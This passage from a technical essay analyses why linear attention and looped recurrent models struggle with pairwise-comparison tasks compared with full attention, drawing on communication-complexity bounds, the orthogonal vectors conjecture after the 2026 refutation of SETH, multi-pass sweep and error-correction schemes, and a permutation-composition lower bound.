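The cut also applies to Match2, better known as 2-Sum, in which the model must decide for each position whether its number and another in the list add up to a multiple of $M$.

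Sanford and colleagues show that one head of full attention can do this with a width of three and numbers of about $\log n$ bits, as long as $M$ is no larger than some power of $n$. To see how so little width can be enough, place the numbers on a clock face with $M$ hours, so that $x$ becomes the angle $\theta = 2\pi x/M$. Let the query for $x_i$ be $(\cos\theta_i, \sin\theta_i)$ and the key for $x_j$ be $(\cos\theta_j, -\sin\theta_j)$. Their score is

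$$\cos\theta_i\cos\theta_j - \sin\theta_i\sin\theta_j = \cos(\theta_i + \theta_j),$$

which equals 1 if $x_i + x_j$ is a multiple of $M$ and is smaller otherwise. With $M = 10$, the numbers 3 and 7 score 1, while 3 and 6 score 0.81.

The third dimension handles the case where no partner exists. For every query, it gives a dummy token a score just below 1 but above the score of any wrong partner. When the scores are multiplied by a large constant, softmax puts nearly all the weight on the partners if there are any, and on the dummy otherwise. Real tokens have value 1 and the dummy has value 0, so the output is very close to the correct answer. The gap between a perfect score and the next best is about $20/M^2$, so the constant must be roughly $M^2 \log n$, which takes only $O(\log n)$ bits to write down.

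A recurrent mixer needs far more. Suppose Alice turns her $N$ bits into $N$ numbers, writing $2i$ if the $i$-th bit is 0 and $2i+1$ if it is 1. Bob wants to know the $i$-th bit, so he appends the number $M - (2i+1)$, with $M$ at least $10N$ so that no other pair can match. His number matches one of Alice's exactly when the bit is 1. A model that solves 2-Sum in one pass can therefore solve INDEX, so its state needs at least $N$ bits.

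Sanford and colleagues state their own lower bound for recurrent networks on a different task, averaging a few freely chosen tokens. On this task, the size of a recurrent network has to grow as a power of the sequence length, while the size of full attention grows only with the logarithm of the length.

Full attention avoids this limit because it lets Bob speak first. His query is compared with every earlier token, so the result depends on what he is looking for. In the game, Bob would send the position he wants, which takes about $\log N$ bits, and Alice would reply with a single bit. With linear attention, Alice has to send her summary before she knows which position Bob wants, and the same summary has to serve every later token's query.

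Each reply in full attention is still small. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) applies the game to a full-attention Transformer whose numbers have $p$ bits, and finds that the players need to exchange only $2p$ bits. Testing two $m$-bit strings for equality without error requires exchanging $m$ bits, so with that paper's input format, $p$ must be at least $m/2$. The advantage of full attention is that every position gets a separate reply, and producing those replies takes a quadratic amount of computation.

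### Counting time instead of bits

2-Sum takes a lot of memory in one pass, but not much time. An ordinary program can solve it in about $n \log n$ steps by sorting the numbers and searching inward from both ends. Recall takes roughly linear time with a hash table. A proof about running time therefore can't rule out fast models for either task. Such a proof needs a task that nobody knows how to solve without trying nearly all the pairs.

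In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) study the task of finding either the most similar or the least similar pair among $n$ documents. They represent each document by a vector of $\ell$ zeros and ones that record which of $\ell$ fixed keywords the document contains. The similarity of two documents is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which equals the number of keywords they share divided by the square root of the product of their keyword counts.

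Alman and Yu proved that several versions of this task need essentially quadratic time if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true. More exactly, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a constant $c$ for which no algorithm solves the task in $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ time with this many keywords:

| Task | Number of keywords |
|---|---|
| Least similar pair, exactly or within any constant factor | $c \log n$ |
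| Most similar pair with one document from each of two sets | $c \log n$ |
| Most similar pair within a single set | $n^{c/\log\log n}$ |

All of these are small compared with $n$, so the documents' total length is not much more than $n$, and anything quadratic in the number of documents is nearly quadratic in the length of the text.

They also showed that one full attention head of width $\ell + 1$, with a feed-forward network before and after it, can tell whether any pair is more similar, or less similar, than a given threshold. Together, the two results would have separated full attention from every faster alternative, including state-space models, sparse attention and designs not yet invented. Only models that kept a quadratic layer would have been exempt.

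The argument starts from $k$-SAT, a problem whose input is a list of clauses, each joining at most $k$ true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true. Checking all assignments of $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ steps. SETH was the conjecture that this is nearly optimal, meaning that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $k$ for which $k$-SAT cannot be solved in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ time.

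We can turn such a puzzle into a search for a pair by splitting the variables into two halves and listing every assignment of each half. Each half-assignment gets a vector with one entry per clause, which is 1 if the half-assignment leaves that clause unsatisfied and 0 otherwise. A pair of half-assignments, one from each half, solves the puzzle exactly when no clause has a 1 in both vectors, meaning the vectors are orthogonal.

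A small example has the clauses "$x$ or $y$" and "not $x$ or not $y$". Setting $x$ to true satisfies only the first clause, so its vector is (0, 1). Setting $y$ to false satisfies only the second, so its vector is (1, 0). The two vectors are orthogonal, and the two settings together satisfy both clauses.

With 40 variables, each list has $2^{20}$ vectors, about a million, and the number of pairs is $2^{40}$, the number of full assignments. Suppose someone could find an orthogonal pair among $N$ vectors in $N^{1.9}$ steps. Then they could solve the puzzle in about $2^{0.95n}$ steps, for every $k$, and SETH would be false. (A preprocessing step keeps the number of clauses, and hence the length of the vectors, small enough.)

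The last step, from orthogonal vectors to documents, is simple for the least similar pair. Orthogonal vectors correspond to documents with no keyword in common, which have similarity 0, the lowest possible. Finding the least similar pair therefore shows whether an orthogonal pair exists. Finding a pair whose similarity is within a fixed multiple of the lowest is no easier, because if the lowest is 0, that pair's similarity must also be 0.

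### What the refutation took away

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves $k$-SAT, for any fixed $k$, in a time that Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

times a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so for large enough $n$ this beats $2^{0.95n}$, $2^{0.01n}$ and every other bound of that form. It refutes SETH, and also the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which said only that 3-SAT needs $2^{cn}$ time for some $c > 0$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes ETH independently. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on October 16 without human input. Both results have machine-checked proofs in Lean.

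Alman and Yu's theorem about fast models has the form "if SETH holds, then no subquadratic algorithm exists". The theorem is still correct, but with a false premise it gives no reason to believe or reject the conclusion. Fortnow points out that the consequences researchers drew from ETH and SETH, including the hardness of orthogonal vectors, may still be true. Alman and Yu's other theorem, that one head of full attention can solve the threshold tasks, doesn't depend on SETH, so it is unaffected.

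The algorithm also provides no practical method for comparing documents. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that it starts to improve on exhaustive search only at around $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which no computer could hold in memory.

For a single pass of linear attention, the loss hardly matters, because the cut argument covers the same task without any conjecture. This can be shown by giving each of $N$ items its own binary code. Alice's vector for an item is the code followed by its complement, and Bob's is the complement followed by the code. For the item 101, Alice's vector is (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) and Bob's is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1). One of Alice's vectors is orthogonal to one of Bob's exactly when both stand for the same item. An extra entry, 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob, keeps Alice's vectors from being orthogonal to each other.

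Alice now lists the vectors of the items whose bit is 1 and fills the remaining places with all-ones vectors. Bob adds the vector of the item he is asking about. The list then contains an orthogonal pair if and only if that item's bit is 1, so detecting such a pair solves INDEX. A one-pass model therefore needs a state of at least $N$ bits to tell whether any two documents have nothing in common, even with only about $2\log_2 N + 1$ keywords.

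The refutation removed the broader claim about models that the cut limits less tightly, such as those that make many passes or look up a few entries in a very large memory.

### Orthogonal vectors without SETH

That broader claim can instead rest on the orthogonal vectors conjecture, an intermediate step in the argument that can be assumed directly. The conjecture is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $c$ such that no algorithm finds an orthogonal pair among $n$ vectors of length $c \log n$ in $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ time. SETH implies this conjecture, because a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast algorithm for SAT. Nobody knows how to prove the converse.

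The conjecture was still open in November 2026, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026). The best known algorithm takes $n^{2 - 1/O(\log c)}$ time. For any fixed $c$, this is slightly better than quadratic, but the saving shrinks toward zero as $c$ grows, so it doesn't contradict the conjecture.

If the conjecture holds, so does Alman and Yu's bound for the least similar pair, since that task contains orthogonal vectors directly. (The conjecture is usually about two separate lists. Two extra keywords, one for each list, make sure that documents from the same list always share something.)

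The proof for the most similar pair with one vector from each of two sets takes a little more work. It replaces each vector $a$ in the first set by $(a, \bar a, 0)$ and each vector $b$ in the second by $(\bar b, 1, b)$, where the bar swaps zeros and ones, and 0 and 1 are blocks of $\ell$ zeros and $\ell$ ones. Each new vector has $\ell$ ones in the first set and $2\ell$ in the second, and a pair shares $\ell - a \cdot b$ ones. Since all the new vectors within each set have the same norm, the most similar pair is the one with the smallest $a \cdot b$, and an orthogonal pair, if there is one, has the highest possible similarity. This construction fails if the two sets are combined into one, because two vectors from the same original set may be more similar than any pair with one vector from each.

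The conjecture has lost a good deal of support. Besides SETH, some researchers had based the hardness of orthogonal vectors in moderate dimension on the Hyperclique Hypothesis, which concerns finding groups of fully connected points in generalized graphs. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted that too, with a proof that came almost entirely from AI. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, had already refuted two other well-known conjectures of the same type. One of them concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero. Decades of failure to beat $n^2$ had looked like good evidence for that conjecture.

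The hardness of orthogonal vectors also has some new support. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, derives it from another hypothesis about exhaustive search, though for vectors whose length is a power of $\log n$, longer than the conjecture requires. For vectors of that longer kind, Chukhin proves without any hypothesis that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need at least $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ gates to solve the problem. This theorem doesn't apply to linear attention, because such circuits are much weaker than a neural network. They need enormous size to compute whether a long string has an odd number of ones, whereas linear attention routinely adds up numbers.

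The weaker satisfiability hypotheses that theorists have proposed since October do not repair the argument. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, consider it plausible that 3-SAT has no algorithm that runs in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ time. That hypothesis would preserve many other results in slightly weaker form. But a subquadratic algorithm for orthogonal vectors would only solve SAT in something like $2^{0.95n}$ time. For large $n$, that is slower than OpenAI's algorithm, so a subquadratic algorithm would not contradict the weaker hypotheses.

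So the main evidence for the conjecture is now that nobody has disproved it, and researchers still assume it on that basis. For example, *Finding the Farthest in High Dimensions* (2026) assumes a randomized form of it to show that certain data structures can't be fast.

The limits on linear attention could rest on a much weaker conjecture. The new 3SUM algorithm takes $n^{1.9992}$ time, which, ignoring constant factors, saves less than 2% of the running time on a billion numbers. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests conjecturing instead that 3SUM needs about $n^{1.5}$ time, though an AI may disprove that too. If orthogonal vectors turned out to have an $n^{1.99}$ algorithm, that conjecture could be weakened in the same way, and an $n^{1.5}$ bound would still rule out every model whose running time is proportional to $n$.

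A proof that doesn't rely on a conjecture is a long way off. Chukhin writes that nobody had proved a lower bound even slightly above linear on general circuits for a problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. That may be out of date. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that a paper by an internal OpenAI model contains such a bound for deciding whether all the items in a list are different, which is itself a question about pairs. The reported bound is $n$ times a power of $\log n$, still far below $n^2$.

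### Approximating attention itself

Researchers have also studied how fast one can compute full attention's output to within a small error. Josh Alman and Zhao Song used SETH to prove a lower bound for this, as Alman and Yu mention. For heads of width about $\log n$, they found a threshold in the size of the entries of the queries, keys and values. As long as the entries stay well below $\sqrt{\log n}$, an algorithm can approximate the output in nearly linear time. Once they reach about $\sqrt{\log n}$, SETH would have ruled out any algorithm that takes $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ time.

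Truncated power series stop working at about the same point, because entries of size $\sqrt{\log n}$ allow scaled scores of about $\log n$, which is enough for a single match to stand out.

The events of October 2026 don't affect the fast algorithm for small entries, but they removed the premise of the lower bound for large entries. Alman and Yu's work suggests a replacement. They show that a single attention head can detect orthogonal vectors, so if the orthogonal vectors conjecture holds, no algorithm can evaluate such a head accurately in $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ time. But linear attention isn't meant to reproduce softmax, so a bound on approximating softmax doesn't by itself show that linear attention must fail at some task.

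### One pass or many

The two kinds of proof have different consequences for a model that repeats its layers. An information bound applies to each pass separately. Each pass can carry another $b$ bits across the cut, so $T$ passes can carry up to $Tb$ bits, and a task that is impossible in one pass may become possible in several. In a game called disjointness, Alice and Bob each hold a set and want to know whether the sets share an item. *Separations* notes that even randomized players need a number of bits proportional to $N$ for this. Talking back and forth doesn't reduce that total, so a model with a fixed-size state needs more passes as the sets grow.

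A lower bound on running time would restrict the benefit of extra passes much more. If one pass takes time proportional to $n$, so does any fixed number of passes. Under the orthogonal vectors conjecture, no fixed number of passes through fixed-width linear attention could find the least similar pair among $n$ documents, and even $n^{0.9}$ passes would be too few. This obstacle doesn't apply to recall, copying or 2-Sum, because ordinary programs solve all three in close to linear time.

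## How can repeating a block supply the comparisons that one pass misses?

Each extra pass can carry more information from the earlier part of a text to the later part, but it helps only if that information is new. *LiSA* (2026), a paper on image models, points out that current linear attention mostly mixes each query with the values just once. A second pass with the same queries, keys and values would return the same result.

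Repeated blocks avoid this because each block adds its output to the hidden vectors. If the first pass gives a position the result of a comparison, that result is still in the position's vector when the second pass begins, and it can change the position's query, key and value. The argument is that with enough passes, every position can get all the comparisons it needs.

### Where the argument comes from

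*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* argues, in two sentences of its future-work section, that blocks with linear operators "can repeat until all necessary comparisons between sequence elements are computed". It gives no proof, no estimate of how many repetitions this would take and no experiment with linear attention.

For support it cites *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019), which studies added memory rather than repeated reading. Its recurrent networks, most of them with a stack as the added memory, learned to recognize correctly nested brackets, such as "([ ])", with up to six kinds of brackets. This is a task about pairs, because each closing bracket must match the latest opening bracket that is still unmatched. A stack handles it in one pass because the network puts each opening bracket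 on top, so when a closing bracket arrives, its partner is the top item. The stack grows with the depth of the nesting, so the network is not limited to a fixed-size state.

Suzgun and colleagues come closest to the repetition argument in their review of earlier work, where they mention Hahn's proof that self-attention cannot recognize brackets of two kinds unless the number of layers or heads grows with the input length. His proof is a reason to let depth grow, but it concerns full attention.

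### A scheme that compares every pair

We can prove that enough passes cover all pairs by giving one method that does it. Take a block with a single mixer, so that each repetition is one pass, and divide the $n$ tokens into groups of $m$. In pass 1, only the first group writes to the state. In pass 2, only the second group does, and so on. At every later position, the mixer returns all $m$ entries, and the feed-forward network (FFN) compares them with the position's own token and stores the outcome in that position's vector. Each pass starts with an empty state, so the groups do not interfere with each other. After $n/m$ passes, every position has been compared with every token before it.

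Here is the scheme for the list 3, 8, 4, 7, 1, 6, 2, 9, with $n = 8$ and $m = 2$. The task is to determine, at each position, whether the number there and an earlier one add up to 10.

| Pass | Numbers written | Pairs compared | Partners found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 8 | 13 | 7 finds 3, 2 finds 8 |
| 2 | 4 and 7 | 9 | 6 finds 4 |
| 3 | 1 and 6 | 5 | 9 finds 1 |
| 4 | 2 and 9 | 1 | none |

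In the first pass, seven later positions read the 3 and six read the 8, making 13 pairs. The four passes together cover all 28 pairs. The position holding the 7 reads the 3, but the position holding the 3 can't read the 7, because the causal mask hides later tokens, as it does in full attention.

The mixer can store the two numbers in a group separately by giving each its own coordinate in the value vector. All keys and queries are 1. The first number $x$ in a group has value $(x, 0)$ and the second has value $(0, x)$, so the state in pass 1 is (3, 8) from the second position on. At the fourth position, which holds 7, the FFN checks the sums 7 + 3 and 7 + 8. It ignores empty coordinates and the position's own number.

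### What the scheme needs

A looped model uses the same weights in every pass, so something in the hidden vectors has to change between passes, or the same tokens would write every time. The simplest choice is a counter, a number that the FFN increases by one in each pass. Designers can also supply the step number directly. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a looped model that receives an extra vector, a "depth embedding", identifying each step. The looped models of Deng and colleagues use a gate to carry part of each position's old vector into the next repetition. The gate has separate learned weights for each repetition, so it could serve the same purpose.

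A model may even learn to count its repetitions without being given a counter. In the model of *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, the vectors of some tokens drift in one direction from one repetition to the next. The paper calls these "sliders" and suggests that the model could use them to count repetitions. The vectors of many other tokens settle at a fixed point. If all the vectors in a text settled, the next repetition would be identical to the last and add no new comparisons.

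A model could also mark each token that has already written, instead of keeping a counter. Linear attention can count the unmarked tokens before each position, because counting is addition. The tokens with fewer than $m$ unmarked tokens before them write next. This takes a second mixer in the block, but it lets the model mark irrelevant tokens at the start so that they never write. A contract that defines 300 terms would then need $300/m$ rounds, however long it is.

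Each token must also write nothing outside its assigned pass. In plain linear attention, the value is a matrix times the hidden vector, so the FFN has to keep part of that vector at zero except in the right pass. The delta rule makes this easier because its write strength $\beta_t$ can be set near 0. Decay has to be off, or the entries fade before late positions read them. If the state shrinks by 1% per token, an entry loses 63% of its strength over 100 tokens.

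$m$ depends on how much a position can read. A head with keys and values of width 64 has a state of 4,096 numbers, but each read returns only 64. Suppose the model represents every word by 16 numbers, each +1 or −1, which is enough to distinguish 65,536 words. The state then has room for 256 words, but one read returns only four. More heads would raise $m$ in proportion.

Each position's vector has a fixed width too, so it can't store the separate outcomes of 10,000 comparisons. It can store a running summary, such as whether a partner has been found, how many have been found, or which match is the best so far. It must also keep the original token, since later passes still have to compare it. The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* makes this easier by feeding in the embedded input again at every repetition.

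### Imitating full attention through one shared node

A running summary is enough to reproduce full attention, because full attention outputs a weighted average. In *On the Connection Between MPNN and Graph Transformer*, Cai, Hy and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem of this kind for graph networks, which process data such as molecules. Each node in these networks (for example, an atom) normally exchanges information only with its neighbors, so designers often add a virtual node that is connected to all the others. This node is a bottleneck like the state in linear attention, since it has a fixed size and information between distant nodes goes through it.

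The theorem says that a network with such a node can approximate one layer of full attention over $n$ nodes as closely as desired, with a fixed width and a number of layers proportional to $n$. The construction is the sweep with $m = 1$. In each layer, the shared node picks out one node $k$ and sends a copy of its vector to all the others. Every node $i$ then computes its own score $s_{ik}$ against that vector and updates two running totals:

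$$N_i \leftarrow N_i + e^{s_{ik}} v_k, \qquad D_i \leftarrow D_i + e^{s_{ik}}.$$

After earlier layers have processed all $n$ nodes in turn, a final layer computes $N_i / D_i$, the softmax average. The process takes $n + 2$ layers in total.

We can check this with three tokens that have values 1, 2 and 3 and scores 12, 16 and 20 against the current query. In the table, we divide both totals by $e^{20}$ to keep the numbers small.

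| Token received | Numerator | Denominator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.0370 | 0.0187 | 1.98 |
| Third | 3.0370 | 1.0187 | 2.98 |

The final ratio is the same 2.98 that full attention gives. Linear attention drops the exponential because it has to add up the earlier tokens before the query is available. Here each token arrives at the querying position separately, so the FFN there has both vectors and can apply the exponential, or any other function, to the score.

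With a fixed number of layers, Cai and colleagues' construction reproduces only linear attention if the width is also fixed. To reach full attention, it needs a width of about $n^d$, where $d$ is the number of features per node. As in the Sumformer theorem, using fewer layers requires more width, and for $d > 2$ the construction takes more computation than computing full attention directly.

In the deep version, the shared node picks out each node in turn by comparing every node's vector with a fixed pointer vector for that turn. This works only if no node's vector is a weighted average of the others and the same pointers work for every input. Cai and colleagues call this assumption strong, and for graphs it is, because a graph's nodes have no natural order. The assumption is easier to meet for text, because if each token's vector includes a code for its position, the pointer for position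 $k$ can be that position's code.

The theorem also allows different weights in each layer, whereas a looped model has only one set. For text, this can again be fixed by spacing the position codes evenly around a circle. Rotating the pointer for position $k$ by a fixed angle then gives the pointer for $k + 1$, and the same rotation works in every pass. In a long text, neighboring codes are very close together, so the scores need a large multiplier. The paper's experiments use much shallower networks than the theorem's construction and do not test it. That construction would need 902 layers for the 900-point map of sea temperatures in one experiment.

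### Correcting errors over several passes

The sweep prevents interference by storing only a few tokens at a time. A model can also store all the tokens at once and use the later passes to correct the errors that interference causes.

Suppose two tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and values 1 and 3. Plain linear attention multiplies each key by its value and sums the results, giving the state (2.8, 2.4). This state returns 2.8 for the first key and 3.6 for the second, so the errors (correct value minus returned value) are −1.8 and −0.6. Each token then adds its error to the value it writes in the next pass.

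| Pass | Values written | State | Returned | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3 | (2.80, 2.40) | 2.80, 3.60 | −1.80, −0.60 |
| 2 | −0.80, 2.40 | (0.64, 1.92) | 0.64, 1.92 | 0.36, 1.08 |
| 3 | −0.44, 3.48 | (1.65, 2.78) | 1.65, 3.22 | −0.65, −0.22 |
| 4 | −1.09, 3.26 | (0.87, 2.61) | 0.87, 2.61 | 0.13, 0.39 |

Applied alone, each correction would remove its own token's error. But the keys have a dot product of 0.6, so each correction also shifts what the other key returns by 0.6 times as much. Each token's new error is then −0.6 times the other token's old one, and over two passes each error shrinks to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of its size. The state approaches (1, 3), which returns both values exactly. The more the keys overlap, the more passes this takes. Shrinking the errors a hundredfold takes 3 passes when the dot product is 0.125, which is typical of random keys of width 64, but 10 when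 it is 0.6 and 44 when it is 0.9.

This procedure is gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks, applied to the state. With $e_i = v_i - S^\top k_i$ for the error of token $i$, the total squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lVert e_i \rVert^2$ falls fastest when the state changes in the direction

$$S \leftarrow S + \eta \sum_i k_i e_i^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, here 1. If the state is empty, each error equals the whole value, so the first step is exactly what plain linear attention writes. Every further pass can take another step. The delta rule also takes gradient steps, but each of its steps looks only at the newest token.

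Deng and colleagues cite Gatmiry and colleagues, who studied whether looped Transformers can learn to perform several steps of gradient descent on examples in their input. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* makes a broader comparison, in which a repeated block learns something like the gradient of an unstated objective and follows it as the model runs.

### Why three values still don't fit

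Error correction cannot store three arbitrary values in a state of two numbers. In the earlier example, the keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and the values are 1, 2 and 3. With a step size of 1, the state alternates forever between (2.8, 4.4) and (−0.32, 0.24).

With a step size of 0.5, the state approaches (1.24, 2.32), and its distance from that point halves in each pass. This is the best two-number state, but it still leaves errors of −0.24, −0.32 and 0.40. Writing them back has no effect, because they cancel:

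$$-0.24\,(1, 0) - 0.32\,(0, 1) + 0.40\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0, 0).$$

So this method can use all of the state's capacity but cannot increase it. The sweep can handle the same three tokens because it writes two in one pass and the third in the next. The results build up in the hidden vectors, so the state never has to hold all three tokens at once.

### The causal mask weakens error correction

In the two-token example, each token read a state that already included the other. But in a causal language model, the first token reads the state before the second one writes. It gets back its own value of 1 and has no error to correct. The second token gets back 3.6 and lowers the value it writes to 2.4. The state is then (2.44, 1.92), which returns 3 for the second key but 2.44 instead of 1 for the first.

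The delta rule with full overwriting reaches exactly this state in one pass. So repeated correction can turn plain linear attention into the delta rule, but it adds nothing to the delta rule itself, because each token already gets back its own value right after writing it.

The model could do better if it started the second pass with the state from the end of the first. The delta rule would then reduce the error on the first value from −1.44 to −0.52, and each later pass would again multiply the error by 0.36. This is safe only for text that the model has already read in full, such as a prompt. If the model is learning to predict the text, the carried-over state would give early positions information about the tokens they are supposed to predict. Deng and colleagues list sharing the state across repetitions as a direction they have not explored.

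This matters for Deng and colleagues' theory of why repetition helps. A single delta-rule update erases along one direction in the state. They multiply the updates that a token makes in $T$ repetitions and conclude that the product can erase along $T$ directions, as long as the keys differ between repetitions. If $T$ is at least the key width and write strengths can reach 2, the product could be any rotation or reflection of the state.

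The algebra is correct, but it applies to a model that updates one state $T$ times for each token before reading the next. In a looped model, each repetition processes the whole text with its own state, so updates from different repetitions never act on the same state. Looping may still help with such tasks because later passes receive better hidden vectors, but this theorem does not prove that it does.

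### A path is not enough

The claim that a model can repeat a block "until" it has made all the comparisons assumes that information is preserved from one pass to the next. Sliding-window attention is a good test of this assumption. In one pass, a position can read the last $w$ tokens, including itself, so it reaches back $w - 1$ places. The farthest token's vector may already contain information from its own window, so a second pass can reach twice as far. Deng and colleagues prove that the reach after $T$ passes is $T(w-1)$, and *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) gives the same formula for a stack of different layers.

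In practice the useful reach can be much shorter. Mistral 7B v0.1, a language model from 2023, has a window of 4,096 tokens, and its developers put its theoretical reach at about 131,000 tokens. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) found that the farthest back the model could retrieve information was between 4,089 and 4,098 tokens, almost exactly one window. It also describes an earlier study in which the same model failed to find a function in a long program if the function was more than about 4,000 tokens back. Assogba and Ren, who ran that study, confirmed that the window was responsible by changing its size.

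One cause is dilution. If attention spreads its weight evenly over the window, the first pass gives each position an average of $w$ vectors, and each later pass averages those averages. With a window of 256 tokens and 16 passes, the influence would center on tokens about 2,040 places back, but no single token would contribute more than about 0.14%. The band of tokens that the influence comes from is $0.58\,w\sqrt{T}$ wide after $T$ passes, which Deng and colleagues give as the effective reach, but the center of the band moves back in proportion to $T$.

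The other cause is the residual connection, which adds a mixer's output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Deng and colleagues model this by having each pass keep a share $\alpha$ of the old vector and take $1 - \alpha$ from attention. They consider values of $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.99 typical of trained models. Information that travels more than one window has to pass through attention at least twice, and each time only the share $1 - \alpha$ gets through. Their bound on the influence of a token $d$ places back is

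$$C\,(1-\alpha)^{\lceil d/w \rceil}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$ and a cutoff of 1%, the useful reach is about 1.5 windows. Deng and colleagues say this reach does not depend on the number of passes. They draw on a post by Guangxuan Xiao, and the summary in MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* makes the same claim for stacked layers.

The claim is too strong, even within this model, because $C$ is not really a constant. Information that needs two trips through attention can make them in any two of the passes. With four passes there are 6 ways to choose them, and with 100 passes there are 4,950. Adding up all the possibilities for $\alpha = 0.95$ gives the following results, with distances measured in windows:

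| Passes | Farthest reach | Average distance | Influence from beyond 1.5 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 16 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 77% |

So the estimate of 1.5 windows is adequate for a few passes but not for 100. The average distance grows steadily with the number of passes, though at this value of $\alpha$ it is only one fortieth of the farthest reach. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) makes a weaker claim than the summary: the effective reach grows more slowly than the number of layers and is biased toward recent tokens.

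These calculations don't limit what a model could learn, because attention does not have to spread its weight evenly. A position could put nearly all its weight on one token at the far edge of its window and copy that token's information into an unused part of its own vector. The next pass could then carry the information further in the same way. Mistral's layers could in principle have relayed information this way, but the measured limit suggests that training did not teach them to do it precisely enough for retrieval.

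Without decay, the state in linear attention carries information across the whole text in a single pass, so distance is not an obstacle. Decay makes distance a problem. If an entry loses 1% per token, only about 0.004% of it is left after 1,000 tokens, and a later pass can help only if some position in between has picked up the entry and writes it again.

### Finding the weights and knowing when to stop

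Like the relay, the sweep shows only that suitable weights exist. Training changes the weights in small steps and keeps the changes that improve predictions. A counter doesn't help the sweep until tokens write selectively, and selective writing doesn't help until the FFN can compare and store what comes back. A model with only one of these parts may predict no better than a model with none, so training might not develop the rest. Error correction is easier to reach in small steps, because even one partial correction makes the stored values more accurate.

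A model that repeats a block until it has finished also needs a way to detect when to stop. In the sweep this is simple. Each group can stop as soon as it has written, because by then it has read its own tokens and those of all the earlier groups. In the example with eight numbers, the 3 and the 8 could stop after the first pass, while the 2 and the 9 would need all four.

The usual method for learning when to stop is adaptive computation time. After each repetition, a small network gives every position a halting probability between 0 and 1. Once a position's probabilities add up to 0.99, its vector no longer changes. Training penalizes each repetition so that the model does not use the maximum number of repetitions at every position.

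Deng and colleagues found this method unstable. A small change in the penalty could make every position stop after one repetition, or make none stop before the maximum. They therefore trained their language models with four repetitions for every text, but the sweep needs more repetitions as the text gets longer.

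## How many repetitions are needed, and what do they cost?

The sweep takes a number of passes proportional to the length of the text. A better scheme might take fewer, but every scheme needs at least the minimum given by the cut argument, because $T$ passes carry at most $T$ times the bits of one state.

### A bound for any number of layers

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact bound of this kind, alongside its main theorem on models that mix full and linear attention. The input is a permutation (a reordering) of $n$ items, $\sigma(1), \dots, \sigma(n)$, followed by a second permutation, $\tau(1), \dots, \tau(n)$. The model must output $\sigma(\tau(1)), \dots, \sigma(\tau(n))$, so every token in the second half has to look up one entry in the first half. If $\sigma$ is 3, 1, 2 and $\tau$ is 2, 1, 3, the answer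 is 1, 3, 2, because the second entry of $\sigma$ is 1, the first is 3 and the third is 2.

Linear attention cannot solve this task if

$$L \cdot H \cdot d(d+1) \cdot p < \log_2(n!).$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, $d$ is the width of a head's keys and values, and $p$ is the number of bits per stored number. A head's state has $d(d+1)$ numbers, $d^2$ for the matrix $S$ and $d$ for the running sum of keys in the original version of linear attention. The left side is therefore the number of bits in all the states. On the right, $n!$ is the number of permutations of $n$ items, and its logarithm is about $n \log_2 n - 1.44n$.

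In the proof, Alice holds $\sigma$ and Bob holds $\tau$. For each layer, Alice sends Bob the state at the end of her half. The causal mask prevents her tokens from using anything in Bob's half, so she needs nothing from Bob and could send all $L$ states at once. Bob knows $\tau$, so he can work out all of $\sigma$ from the correct output. Different permutations must therefore produce different messages, and if there are fewer possible messages than permutations, the model gets some input wrong.

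The proof doesn't use the weights, so it holds whether or not the layers share them. For a looped model with $N$ layers and $T$ repetitions, $L$ is the total number of layer passes, $N \times T$.

Take 4,096 items, which make a text of 8,192 tokens. The right side is then about 43,250 bits. One head of width 16 with 16-bit numbers carries 16 × 17 × 16 = 4,352 bits per pass, so nine passes are too few and the model needs at least ten. Larger states make the bound much weaker:

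| Heads × width | Bits per pass | Items at which one pass becomes too few | Minimum passes for a million items |
|---|---|---|---|
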